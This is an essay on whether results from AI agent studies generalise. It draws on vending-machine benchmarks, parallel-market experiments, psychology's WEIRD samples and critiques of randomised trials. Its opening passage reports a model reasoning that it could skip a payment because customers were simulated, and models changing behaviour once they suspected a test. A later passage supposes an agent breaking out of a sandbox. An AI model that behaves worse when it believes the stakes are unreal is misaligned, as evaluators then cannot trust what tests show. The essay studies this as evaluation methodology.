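Simulated businesses were doing much better by then. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores agents on their cash after a year. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, but the company estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. The contrast with Andon Market does not show the effect of real money, because the shop also has much higher expenses. Its rent comes to $90,000 a year before wages, while the original simulation's daily fee comes to $730 a year. Many new shops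 with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs has no such shop for comparison.

The simulated runs suggest that beliefs about the stakes affect behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 also often knew that it was in a simulation, but this sometimes made it avoid collusion for fear of a programmed punishment. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, suspected its suppliers of being part of a trap and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Nobody randomised these beliefs, and the models differ in other ways, so the examples cannot show how much the beliefs mattered.

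### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to changing only whether the stakes are real. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel copies of a market. The employees would exchange goods according to only one copy, and learned which one after the experiment. In that copy, the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second copy also used only Opus 4.5, but its deals never took effect.

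Anthropic does not compare these two copies. A comparison would probably have shown little besides chance differences, because none of the four routes could affect the agents while they were bargaining. The agents had no obvious way to know which market was real, people could not intervene, and no goods changed hands until trading had finished.

The copies also allowed a comparison between models. In the two mixed markets, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that, across all four copies, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Most of these deals were imaginary, but the employees set their prices knowing that they might really have to part with their things, which should have limited hypothetical bias.

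The studies of agents therefore differ greatly in how well they isolate the stakes:

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o at $50 and $5,000 a point | Only the stated stake |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Only the stated consequence of success |
| *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* | The stated consequences, the subject and the amount of detail |
| Project Deal's two all-Opus markets | Whether people carry out the deals, and whether staff could watch |
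| Vending-Bench and Project Vend | The money, model, customers, suppliers, length and human help |
| Project Vend's two phases | The models, tools, procedures and customers' habits, with real money in both |

Economists' practice of paying one participant in ten suggests a way to test the effect of belief without lying to the agents. Researchers could run many copies of a market like Project Deal's and tell the agents in each copy that the chance of people carrying out the deals was zero, one in ten or 100%. They would draw lots only after trading had ended, so until then the markets would differ only in what the agents had been told. If the agents behaved the same in all three conditions, the researchers could turn to the other routes, perhaps by letting the same office staff haggle with one agent for real money and with another for play money.

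## Can results from one kind of subject be generalised?

Even if researchers ran many copies of that market, they would learn only how agents built on one model respond to the stakes, and another model might respond differently. Critics of psychology make a similar complaint about its human subjects, who come mostly from one part of the world.

### Psychology's usual subjects

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, argued that behavioural scientists make claims about all of humanity after studying people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In a count they cite from leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96 per cent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population, and 68 per cent came from the United States alone. In the main journal of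 social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample would do little harm if people everywhere behaved alike, or if the sample were near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues found many cases where neither was true. One is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. When researchers tested it in 16 societies in the 1960s, the illusion was strongest among American undergraduates, who saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. The researchers suggested that people acquire it by growing up among square-cornered buildings.

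Economic games gave similarly varied results. In the ultimatum game, proposers in industralised countries typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 30 per cent. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on such games in the fifteen small-scale communities mentioned earlier. The textbook model of a purely selfish player failed in all of them, but in different ways. People cooperated more in societies that relied more on markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in everyday life. In a second project, which covered fifteen societies, American adults gave the most in the dictator game, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. In almost half of these societies, people became more willing to reject offers as those offers rose above an equal split.

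Narrow samples can also lead to the wrong theory. Three theorists modelled how behaviour in the ultimatum game might have evolved, and could match the undergraduates' behaviour only by adding reputation to the model. Henrich and colleagues point out that theorists with data only from the Tsimane would have seen no need to add it.

*Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) agrees that psychology's samples are too narrow but doubts that the games reveal deep psychological differences. People may instead interpret the games differently, as the Orma did when one reminded them of harambee. If so, researchers who use identical instructions in two societies may be running two different experiments.

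### The same experiments in many places

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the effects recurred. The study also estimated τ, the standard deviation of each effect across samples after removing sampling error. τ was above 0.2, a moderate amount, for only one effect, and near 0.1 for eight others. An exploratory comparison found little difference between more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

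List instead takes the same project as evidence that replication depends heavily on location, because an effect can hold at 30 sites and fail to appear at six others. But sampling error alone could produce that pattern. Suppose an effect is half a standard deviation everywhere, and each of 36 sites tests 120 people in two equal groups. Each site would have about a 78 per cent chance of a significant result, so about eight would miss the effect.

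Many Labs 2 is still weaker evidence against Henrich and colleagues than it appears. Of the 28 effects it tested, 13 did not replicate, and an effect that does not exist cannot vary much between countries. Most of the effects that varied significantly were among the largest. The most striking contrasts in their review also involved foragers and small farming communities, which may differ from students much more than volunteers in one country differ from those in another.

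Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, asked whether students are unrepresentative of other people in North America. They surveyed about 90 per cent of Caltech's undergraduates and a smaller group at the University of British Columbia, then compared them with a more representative American sample of 1,000 people and with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job site. The students were closer to economists' ideal of a rational decision maker, and the other samples' answers were noisier. But the correlations between behaviours were similar in every sample, so if students who scored high on one measure tended to score high on another, people in the other samples tended to do so too.

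Here too, the direction of a result may carry over when its size does not. In *Beyond the lab* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, Snowberg gives the example of discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less. Students discount the future less than other people do, but this difference matters only if a policy depends on the exact rate.

### When the design matters more than the people

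*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compares three sources of variation: population, experimental design and data analysis. It uses projects that varied one of these while holding the other two fixed. The median τ was 0.06 standard deviations of the outcome between populations and 0.23 between designs. The choice of analysis also mattered a great deal, but the studies that varied it did not use comparable units.

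If the sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = sampling variance + τ² for population + τ² for design + τ² for analysis

If a study has a standard error of 0.10, adding the median variation between populations raises it to about 0.12. Adding the variation between designs as well raises it to about 0.26, and that figure still leaves out variation between analyses. A researcher who wants a conclusion that holds beyond one procedure may therefore gain more from trying a second procedure than from running the study in a second country.

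The evidence behind this comparison is uneven. Holzmeister and colleagues had 70 estimates for populations, but only 11 for designs (from two papers) and five for analyses (from three). The population estimates come partly from the Many Labs projects, so they too include effects that may not exist. Each τ also depends on the range of populations, designs or analyses researchers happened to cover. A project that compared Californian students with the San would probably find a larger population τ than one that compared two universities.

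### Many runs of one model

Three hundred runs of one model are repeated measurements of a single subject, so they give very little information about how models differ.

Suppose that researchers want to know how often agents invent a phone number when a form requires one. They score a run 100 if the agent invents one and 0 if it doesn't. The score for run j of model i is then

score = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

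where μ is the average for the whole population of models, bᵢ is how far model i departs from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the chance variation in a single run. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between models and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same model. Averaging r runs divides the chance variance by r, but leaves bᵢ unchanged because it is the same in every run. One model's average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/r. Averaging over m independently chosen models divides this by m:

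variance of the mean = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(m × r)

For example, the standard deviation might be 15 points between models (σ_b) and 40 points between runs of the same model (σ_w). The second figure is about right for something that happens in a fifth of runs. With one model and 300 runs, the variance is 225 + 5.3, so the standard error is 15.2 points. With ten models and 30 runs each, the variance is 22.5 + 5.3, so the standard error is 5.3 points.

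| Models | Runs of each | Standard error for the models tested | Standard error for the population of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The first row is the most misleading in practice. A single-model study would report the 2.3, and its data could not reveal the 15.2, because nobody can estimate the variation between models from one model.

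The best split also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the most precise number of runs per model is

r = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(cost of adding a model ÷ cost of one run)

If adding a model costs nine times as much as a run, this gives eight runs per model. If the two cost the same, as they might in an expensive open-world study, it gives about three.

Experiments that compare two conditions on the same model need fewer models, because a model's general tendency to invent numbers cancels out. The number needed then depends on how much the treatment effect varies between models. If the standard deviation of that effect across models were 5 points, testing one model with 150 runs per condition would give a standard error of 6.8 points, and testing ten models with 15 runs per condition on each would give 4.9. Using more models still helps, but much less than when the researcher wants to estimate the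 overall rate.

### Models with a common ancestry

The formula assumes that researchers draw models independently, which they can hardly do. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Models from one developer may also share data and training methods. Ten models may therefore share the same quirk, which would make them a poor sample of models in general.

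If any two models' departures from the average have a correlation of ρ, the first part of the formula becomes σ_b² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With a ρ of 0.5, the standard error for ten models with 30 runs each rises from 5.3 to 11.4 points. Adding more models could never bring it below 10.6. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation probably differs between behaviours. For example, models might agree closely on arithmetic but not on when to ask for help.

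Whether a shared quirk counts as an error depends on which population researchers want to describe. If they care only about the ten models that businesses now use, and test all ten, the quirk is part of the correct answer, and the only error left is the 2.3 points from chance variation between runs. But if they care about next year's models, the quirk may disappear when developers change their methods, and nobody can draw a random sample from models that don't exist yet.

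The population of AI agents can turn over within months, a problem psychologists rarely face to the same degree. Researchers can test several successive versions from each developer to see whether a result persists or follows a trend, although a new training method could still break the pattern. They also have to decide how to weight the models. Suppose three models invent a number in 40, 10 and 10 per cent of runs, and the first handles 80 per cent of all tasks while the others handle 10 per cent each. The average rate is 20 per cent if every model counts equally, but 34 per cent if the models are weighted by their share of tasks.

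### Ten models, four descriptions

The gap between test and production behaviour varied widely among the six models, even though OpenAI had made them all. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the prompt, running ten models through 12 classic experiments, including games closely related to the ultimatum game, to see whether the models would reproduce the results of human participants. Each model took part under four conditions: with no description of itself, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with a set of demographic details, and with those details plus a life story. The main score estimates the probability that the models' data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

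The average score was 0.397, and the best was 0.53, for Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details. Adding those details to a blank prompt raised the score for nine of the ten models. The life story then raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a researcher who tested it on only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

Liu and colleagues write that the largest swings came from changing the description rather than the model. Their overall scores do not clearly support this. The standard deviation was about 5 points on a 100-point scale between models given the same description, and about 4 points between descriptions given to the same model. Both figures probably include some chance variation. The ten models also came from only seven developers, with three from OpenAI and two from Google, so they were not ten independent samples.

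The variance formula must therefore include the prompt and scaffold too. Suppose that scaffolds add a standard deviation of 10 points. If all ten models use the same scaffold, the full scaffold variance of 100 remains, and the standard error rises from 5.3 to 11.3 points. If researchers give each model a different scaffold, chosen at random, the scaffold variance shrinks to 10 and the standard error is about 6.2. But they can then no longer tell whether a particular model did badly because of its scaffold. To separate the two, they would have to run several scaffolds on every model, as Liu and colleagues did with their descriptions. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring test suggest that such choices can even reverse an effect.

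Pooling answers from several models can make effects harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing one of the ten models at random for each trial and treating the answers as one sample. The mixture scored between 0.27 and 0.37, significantly below the median single model, because differences between models added noise within each condition. Researchers can avoid this by running every condition on every model, calculating the effect for each model and then averaging the effects.

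The low scores are also a reason not to use models in place of people. Even when a model reproduced some human effects, it was poor at predicting which effects would be large and which small. The human results also came from WEIRD samples, so a model with a perfect score would have matched only the subjects that Henrich and colleagues consider unusual.

### When one model is enough

A study of a single model can still be useful. If one agent breaks out of a sandbox, that refutes the claim that no agent can, however unusual its model may be. Similarly, results from the San showed that the Müller-Lyer illusion is not universal, and testing more American undergraduates could not have changed that. Ecologists who manipulate a single lake sometimes rely on a similar argument. A regulator may have reason enough to act if one widely used model can cause serious harm, whether or not other models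 can too.

The event still has to be what it seems. If a researcher gave the agent the password, or prompted it towards the result over hundreds of attempts, the finding is much less interesting. One success also does not show how many models would do the same. Even if ten independently chosen models all did something, as many as 26 per cent of models might not do it, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

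Failing to find a behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding it. If a model never does something in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks. The 300 runs set no limit on the rate for any other model.

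## What does a randomised trial show about other places?

Testing more models in the same shop does not show how agents would perform in other shops. An agent's results also depend on its customers, its suppliers and the staff who fix things when they break, and these differ from site to site. Economists face the same difficulty when they run a randomised trial of a social programme in a few districts and governments elsewhere want to use the result.

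In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright object to treating such trials as a "gold standard", as if the method guaranteed that a result was true and would hold wherever it was applied. They do not oppose the trials themselves.

### What randomisation secures

Randomisation gives an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect among the people in the trial. "Unbiased" means that the errors would cancel out if researchers repeated the random draw endlessly with the same people. The librarian tosses the coins only once, and that draw may put too many forgetful borrowers in one group. A trial therefore eliminates the other factors that might explain a difference in outcomes only on average, over many repeated draws. For this reason, Deaton and Cartwright reject the claim, made in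 a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, that a trial eliminates every such factor.

Random assignment often produces unbalanced groups in small trials. Suppose eight shops agree to test an AI agent, four of them have an engineer on staff, and the researcher picks four of the eight at random to receive the agent. There is a 49 per cent chance that at least three of the four shops with engineers end up in the same group. The researcher can prevent this by drawing two shops from those with engineers and two from those without. But this requires knowing beforehand that engineers matter, and people often praise randomisation because it seems to make such knowledge unnecessary.

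Randomisation lets researchers calculate how large the chance errors are likely to be, which Deaton and Cartwright consider its real virtue, but this calculation can go wrong. They cite Alwyn Young, who rechecked 2,027 regressions from 53 papers in American Economic Association journals by comparing each estimate with what other random assignments of the treatment would have produced. For 30 to 40 per cent of the individual effects that the papers reported as significant, he could not rule out that the treatment had affected nobody.

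### When a few people gain a lot

An average can be hard to estimate if a few people respond far more strongly than the rest. For example, a bank might pick 50 of 100 small businesses at random and lend to them. The businesses are alike except that a loan would earn one of them an extra $10,000 and cost each of the others $50, so the true average gain is $50.50. If that one business gets a loan, the trial will show an average gain of $151. If it doesn't, the trial will show an average loss of $50. The trial is unbiased because these two equally likely estimates average $50.50, but neither is close to that figure.

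The negative estimate is the more misleading of the two. It arises when the successful business is in the other group, and because the borrowers' gains then hardly vary, the loss of $50 may look statistically significant. Nobody would put much trust in the $151 estimate, because the successful business is then among the borrowers and its huge gain raises the standard error to about $200.

Deaton and Cartwright simulated a more realistic version, in which the average effect in the population was zero but a few people gained a great deal. A test at the 5 per cent level should find an effect in about 5 per cent of such trials. It found an effect in 14 per cent of trials with 25 people in each group, and in 6 per cent of trials with 500 in each group. Larger samples reduce the problem, but many trials are small, and their outcomes often involve money, where extreme values are common.

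The loan example also shows that a treatment can have a positive average effect and still harm nearly everyone. Researchers cannot tell from a trial alone how many people gained, because they cannot observe the treatment's effect on any one person. They can compare subgroups, but if they compare enough of them, some will differ by chance. For example, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks found a clear benefit overall, but no significant benefit for patients born under Libra or Gemini.

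### The conditions a treatment needs

Few treatments work alone. Deaton and Cartwright use the term "support factors" for the other things that must be present. A television left on can burn down a house, for example, but only if the wiring is faulty and there is something nearby to catch fire. They write the outcome for person i as

Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ) × Tᵢ + other causes

where Tᵢ is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, wᵢ describes the person's support factors, and θ(wᵢ) is the effect that those factors allow. The average treatment effect is the average of θ(wᵢ), so two places have the same effect only if this average is the same in both. Even a perfect trial in one place gives no information about the support factors in the other.

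Cartwright's best-known example is about child nutrition. *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver, 2002) describes the state's programme as one of very few in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. The programme combined extra food with advice to mothers. Bangladesh then tried much the same approach, but *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, a World Bank evaluation, concluded that the project had played "a small role, if any" in the country's progress on nutrition.

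The project advised mothers, but in many Bangladeshi households they did not make the important decisions about food. Husbands often did the shopping, and a mother-in-law might decide who ate what. The advice may have been as good as in Tamil Nadu, but these mothers had less power to follow it. Some of the extra food also replaced meals at home, and mothers did not always act on what they had learned.

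White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, evaluated the Bangladesh project without randomisation, by matching similar areas and comparing how they changed over time. But a randomised trial in Tamil Nadu would not have helped the planners, because it could not have shown who buys the food in Bangladesh. *Randomised trials in context* (2015), a review of trials in medicine and policy, makes the same point more generally, that a successful trial is good evidence that a treatment helped some of its participants, but anyone who wants to use it elsewhere needs further evidence.

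Sometimes that evidence is easy to find. Many governments pay poor parents to send their children to school or a clinic. Deaton and Cartwright list what has to be true for these payments to work. Parents must want the money and have no strong objection to school or vaccination, there must be schools and clinics nearby with enough staff, and the agency in charge must care about the families. These conditions hold in many countries, so it is unsurprising that the payments have often worked.

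The outcome also depends on what people have without the treatment. Banerjee and colleagues (2015) tested a package of livestock, training and help with living costs for very poor families in six countries. It produced lasting gains nearly everywhere, but not in Honduras, where the families' chickens died. Another trial in South India did not reproduce the success, because the control group had access to much the same benefits. An AI agent may likewise seem useless in a company whose software already does the job.

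### What defenders of trials reply

In a 2010 reply to Deaton and other critics, Imbens argued that economists had gained credibility by paying more attention to internal validity and stating more clearly which population an estimate described. A reliable narrow answer is often more useful than an unreliable broad one. Studies without randomisation also come from a particular place and time, so their results may not apply elsewhere either.

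In *The Experimental Approach to Development Economics* (2009), Banerjee and Duflo accepted that a trial's results depend on its setting, but pointed out that experimenters can repeat the trial in places chosen for their differences. With enough trials in sufficiently varied places, researchers could learn how the effect is distributed across places.

Deaton and Cartwright answer with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that is fed every morning and expects this to continue, until the farmer wrings its neck on Christmas morning. More mornings would not have helped, because the chicken did not understand why the farmer was feeding it. This is a fair objection to repeating a trial wherever it is convenient. The objection is weaker if researchers pick sites that test an explanation, for instance by trying the nutrition advice both where mothers control the food and where they do not.

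Another defence of randomisation is that it can persuade sceptics. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg imagine a school administrator who believes that children's results depend on their parents and hardly at all on their school. She would learn the most by sending deprived children to supposedly good schools and privileged children to supposedly bad ones. But people who don't share her beliefs might dismiss her results, and a random allocation would be more likely to convince them. Deaton and Cartwright agree that randomisation makes sense when an audience has reason to distrust the experimenters, though they think science should normally build on what researchers already know. A company that tests its own AI agent has good reason to randomise because its audience is distrustful.

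Supporters and critics of randomised trials have moved somewhat closer. Deaton writes in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that they have learned from one another, at least to some extent.

### Randomising changes who takes part

In List's model, people consider their chance of receiving the treatment before they join a study. Heckman and Smith had already argued in *Assessing the Case for Social Experiments* (1995) that random assignment can itself change who takes part. For example, an organisation that runs a training course may have to attract extra applicants to fill a control group, including some it would not normally accept. The trial then gives a sound estimate for a different group of people from the one the course would normally train.

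Organisations can refuse to take part too. In the 1980s, researchers evaluating a large US job-training programme approached more than 200 local centres and recruited only 16. Many centres did not want to turn eligible people away at random. The 16 that agreed may have been unusual in ways that affected how well their training worked.

The same problem arose later in a trial of AI tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as repairing faults or adding features, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. For those tasks, most of them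 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the slowdown. But the result comes from developers who already knew their code very well and used tools from early 2025. Someone new to a project might have worked faster with the same tools.

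METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers had become less willing to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

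Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 40 per cent of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 20 per cent. If developers hold back three-quarters of the tasks where AI helps, those tasks make up only a fifth of what remains, and the trial will show a saving of 8 per cent. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair, but only for the tasks that developers submitted.

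In METR's second study, AI reduced task times by an estimated 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a 9 per cent increase. METR believes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers these figures too unreliable to show by how much. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools, and the second study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of their effect either.

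A trial can also understate how much time AI saves if people in the control group secretly use it, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to such trials. If AI cut the time a task takes by 20 per cent and the control group used it on a quarter of their tasks, their average time would fall by 5 per cent, and the trial would show a saving of only about 16 per cent.

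### The first sites are seldom typical

Only random sampling makes a trial's participants representative of a wider population. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) points out that medical trials rarely use it, because they enrol patients as they arrive at the clinic. Sites are rarely chosen at random either, and the first organisations to volunteer may be those where a treatment works best.

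Allcott (2015) tested this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. He studied home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The company Opower produced them for electricity and gas utilities across the United States, and households were chosen at random to receive them. Allcott had results from 111 trials covering 8.6 million households.

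He used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. Conditions for prediction were unusually good, because each trial was large, the letters were similar everywhere, and he used detailed customer data to adjust for differences between sites. The predictions were still substantially too high.

One reason was that utilities in areas with many environmentally minded residents tended to adopt the reports early, and their customers responded more strongly. Another was that utilities first sent the reports to households that used a lot of energy, which had more to cut, and only later to others. Recruiting more households at the first ten sites would have made Allcott's prediction more precise without correcting the error.

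The early trials still showed the correct direction of the effect, so they could have misled only a utility that had to weigh the savings against the cost.

### Predicting the effect at the next site

The effects of some treatments vary much more between sites than those of energy reports. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected results from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, one study's result correctly predicted the sign of another's only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Programmes run by governments also tended to have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. Deaton and Cartwright report that even for payments to parents, 29 estimates in Vivalt's data ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in school attendance to a rise of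 38, although all but four were positive.

Part of this variation is sampling error. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) separated sampling error from real differences in effect across seven randomised trials of small loans in different countries. Sampling error accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the trials' results, and the real differences were moderate. If the results had a standard deviation of 10, their variance would be 100. The true effects would account for 40 of that, giving them a standard deviation of about 6.3. The average effect on households' businesses and spending was small and might have been negligible.

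Meager's results are therefore more encouraging about generalising than Vivalt's. This may be because Meager studied one fairly uniform treatment, whereas Vivalt grouped programmes that differed more in what they did.

Once researchers have estimated the real variation between sites, they can predict what will happen at a new one. They need to distinguish between two intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average effect over all sites, and a prediction interval shows where the effect at the next site is likely to fall. If effects follow a normal distribution, the two 95 per cent intervals are

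confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = mean ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean and τ is again the standard deviation of the true effects, here between sites. Take an agent that saves its users 10 hours a month on average, with a standard error of 2 and a τ of 8. The confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 hours. The prediction interval runs from about −6 to 26, because √(4 + 64) is about 8.2. The agent clearly saves time on average, but there is an 11 per cent chance that it will waste time at the next site.

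Testing at more sites narrows the first interval and hardly changes the second. The table assumes that each trial measures the effect at its own site almost perfectly:

| Sites tested | Standard error of the mean | Interval for the average effect | Interval for the next site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 6 to 14 | −6 to 26 |
| 64 | 1 | 8 to 12 | −6 to 26 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 9 to 11 | −6 to 26 |

To narrow the prediction interval, researchers must find out why the sites differ. If the agent saved 18 hours at sites with an engineer and 2 hours at the others, a manager who knew this could predict the saving at their own site almost exactly.

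The prediction interval should be somewhat wider, because researchers must also estimate τ. With 16 sites, a common correction widens it to about −8 to 28. The formula also assumes that the next site comes from the same population as the sites already tested. This was not true of Allcott's first ten sites, so a prediction interval based on them would have been centred in the wrong place.

### A local estimate or a distant trial?

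A policymaker may have to choose between a randomised trial from another country and a local study without randomisation, which may be biased because the people who got the treatment differed from those who did not. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) compared these two kinds of estimate for the effects of smaller classes and private schools on pupils. In both cases, simple local comparisons were a better guide than trials from another country.

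Whether this holds elsewhere depends on how the bias of the local study compares with the variation between places. If each estimate has a standard error of 3 and τ is again 8, the typical errors are as follows:

| Evidence | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One trial at another site | √(8² + 8² + 3²) | 11.7 |
| Average of trials at 16 sites | √(8² + 2²) | 8.2 |
| Local study with a bias of 6 | √(6² + 3²) | 6.7 |
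| Local study with a bias of 10 | √(10² + 3²) | 10.4 |

The variation between places counts twice in the first row because both the trial's site and the new one may differ from the average. A local study is more accurate than a single distant trial even if its bias is fairly large, but it needs a smaller bias to be more accurate than the average of many trials.

Nobody can tell from a local study's own data how biased it is, and people who want a programme to succeed can easily persuade themselves that the bias is small. The comparison still shows that randomisation alone is not enough reason to prefer a distant trial to a local study.

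### Claims that go further than the sample

Researchers often write as though the results of their field experiments applied everywhere. Tan, Zhao and Zizzo (2023), in *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments*, compared the main claims in 520 papers from 21 economics journals with the experiments behind them. They checked whether each claim matched its experiment in country, in the subjects' profession, age and gender, and in what was at stake, such as money or health. One paper studied a property tax department in Punjab, Pakistan, and drew a lesson for governments in general.

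Only about one in five field experiments matched its claims on at least three of the five points. Natural field experiments did no better on this measure than the other types, and only 16 per cent of them limited their claims to the country where they took place. Papers with an author from one of the 20 top-ranked institutions generalised more widely than other papers.

The count of one in five is somewhat harsh, because Tan and colleagues often lacked information on age or gender and counted that as a mismatch. When they left out age and gender, natural field experiments did better than the other types, but only about one in ten matched on all three remaining points. A mismatch is also not necessarily a mistake. Hunger probably affects the body in much the same way in Shanghai as in Chicago, so a study of hungry patients in one city may well apply in the other. But researchers should give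 a reason for applying a result elsewhere, and a natural setting does not provide one.

### Agents with willing partners

A company that agrees to let an AI agent handle real work is often enthusiastic about AI and has skilled staff, tidy data and customers who forgive mistakes. These may be the support factors the agent needs. The app-building agent, for instance, relied on accounts and a virtual Mac that specialists had set up for it.

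Suppose an agent saves 30 hours a month in companies where an engineer looks after it, and wastes 5 hours a month in companies where nobody does. If nine in ten of the trial's partners have such an engineer, the agent will save an average of 26.5 hours in the trial. If only three in ten companies in the wider market have one, it will save an average of 5.5 hours there. Reweighting the results could correct for this, but only if the researchers recorded which partners had an engineer and included enough partners without one.

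The bias could also go the other way. A well-run company may have little left for an agent to improve, much as the experienced developers in METR's study may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers. In a trial of how much damage an agent can do, careful partners will make it look safer than it is, just as Andon Labs' precautions may have limited its vending machines' losses.

Researchers who can't sample companies at random can still reduce or measure the bias that comes from relying on willing ones. They can list every company they approached and the reasons for each refusal, so that readers can see how unusual the partners are. If more companies volunteer than the researchers can handle, they can draw lots instead of choosing the most promising. They can also pay a few reluctant companies to take part and see whether their results differ from the volunteers' results.

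They can also randomise the support itself, by providing an engineer at half the sites. With 20 partners in each half and a standard deviation of 15 hours between sites, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 hours. That would be small enough to detect a gap as large as the 35 hours in the example, and a company without an engineer would then know which of the two results to expect.

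## Why do successful pilots fail at scale?

A researcher can find and pay engineers for 20 sites. If 20,000 companies then want the agent, there may not be enough good engineers, and those still available may charge more. Many social programmes have similarly become less effective when a government or charity expanded them after a successful small experiment. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, in *What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, attribute this "voltage drop", as it is commonly called, to errors of statistical inference, unrepresentative participants and an unrepresentative situation. Situational differences include weaker delivery, more expensive inputs and effects on people outside the programme.

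### What can go wrong

The pilot's result may have been false or too high. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) argues that competition between researchers makes this worse, because policymakers tend to pick the programme with the largest measured effect. Suppose several teams test equally good programmes, each with a true effect of 2 points and a standard error of 2. The largest estimate will average about 4.3 points with five teams and about 5.7 with 20. Because the true effect is only 2 points, the chosen programme will tend to do worse at scale than in its pilot, even if nothing about it changes.

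Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that governments wait to act on a finding until it has at least a 95 per cent probability of being true. If one hypothesis in ten is true and each study has a power of 0.8, one successful replication is enough. With a power of 0.2, even two successful replications raise the probability to only 88 per cent. Collaborative Strategic Reading, a method for teaching reading comprehension, looked promising in early studies, but researchers found no discernible effect overall when they repeated it in five districts in Oklahoma and Texas.

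The participants may also have been unusually likely to benefit. Early studies that specifically recruited adolescent women found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. Similarly, patients in medical trials follow instructions more closely than they would without a researcher supervising them.

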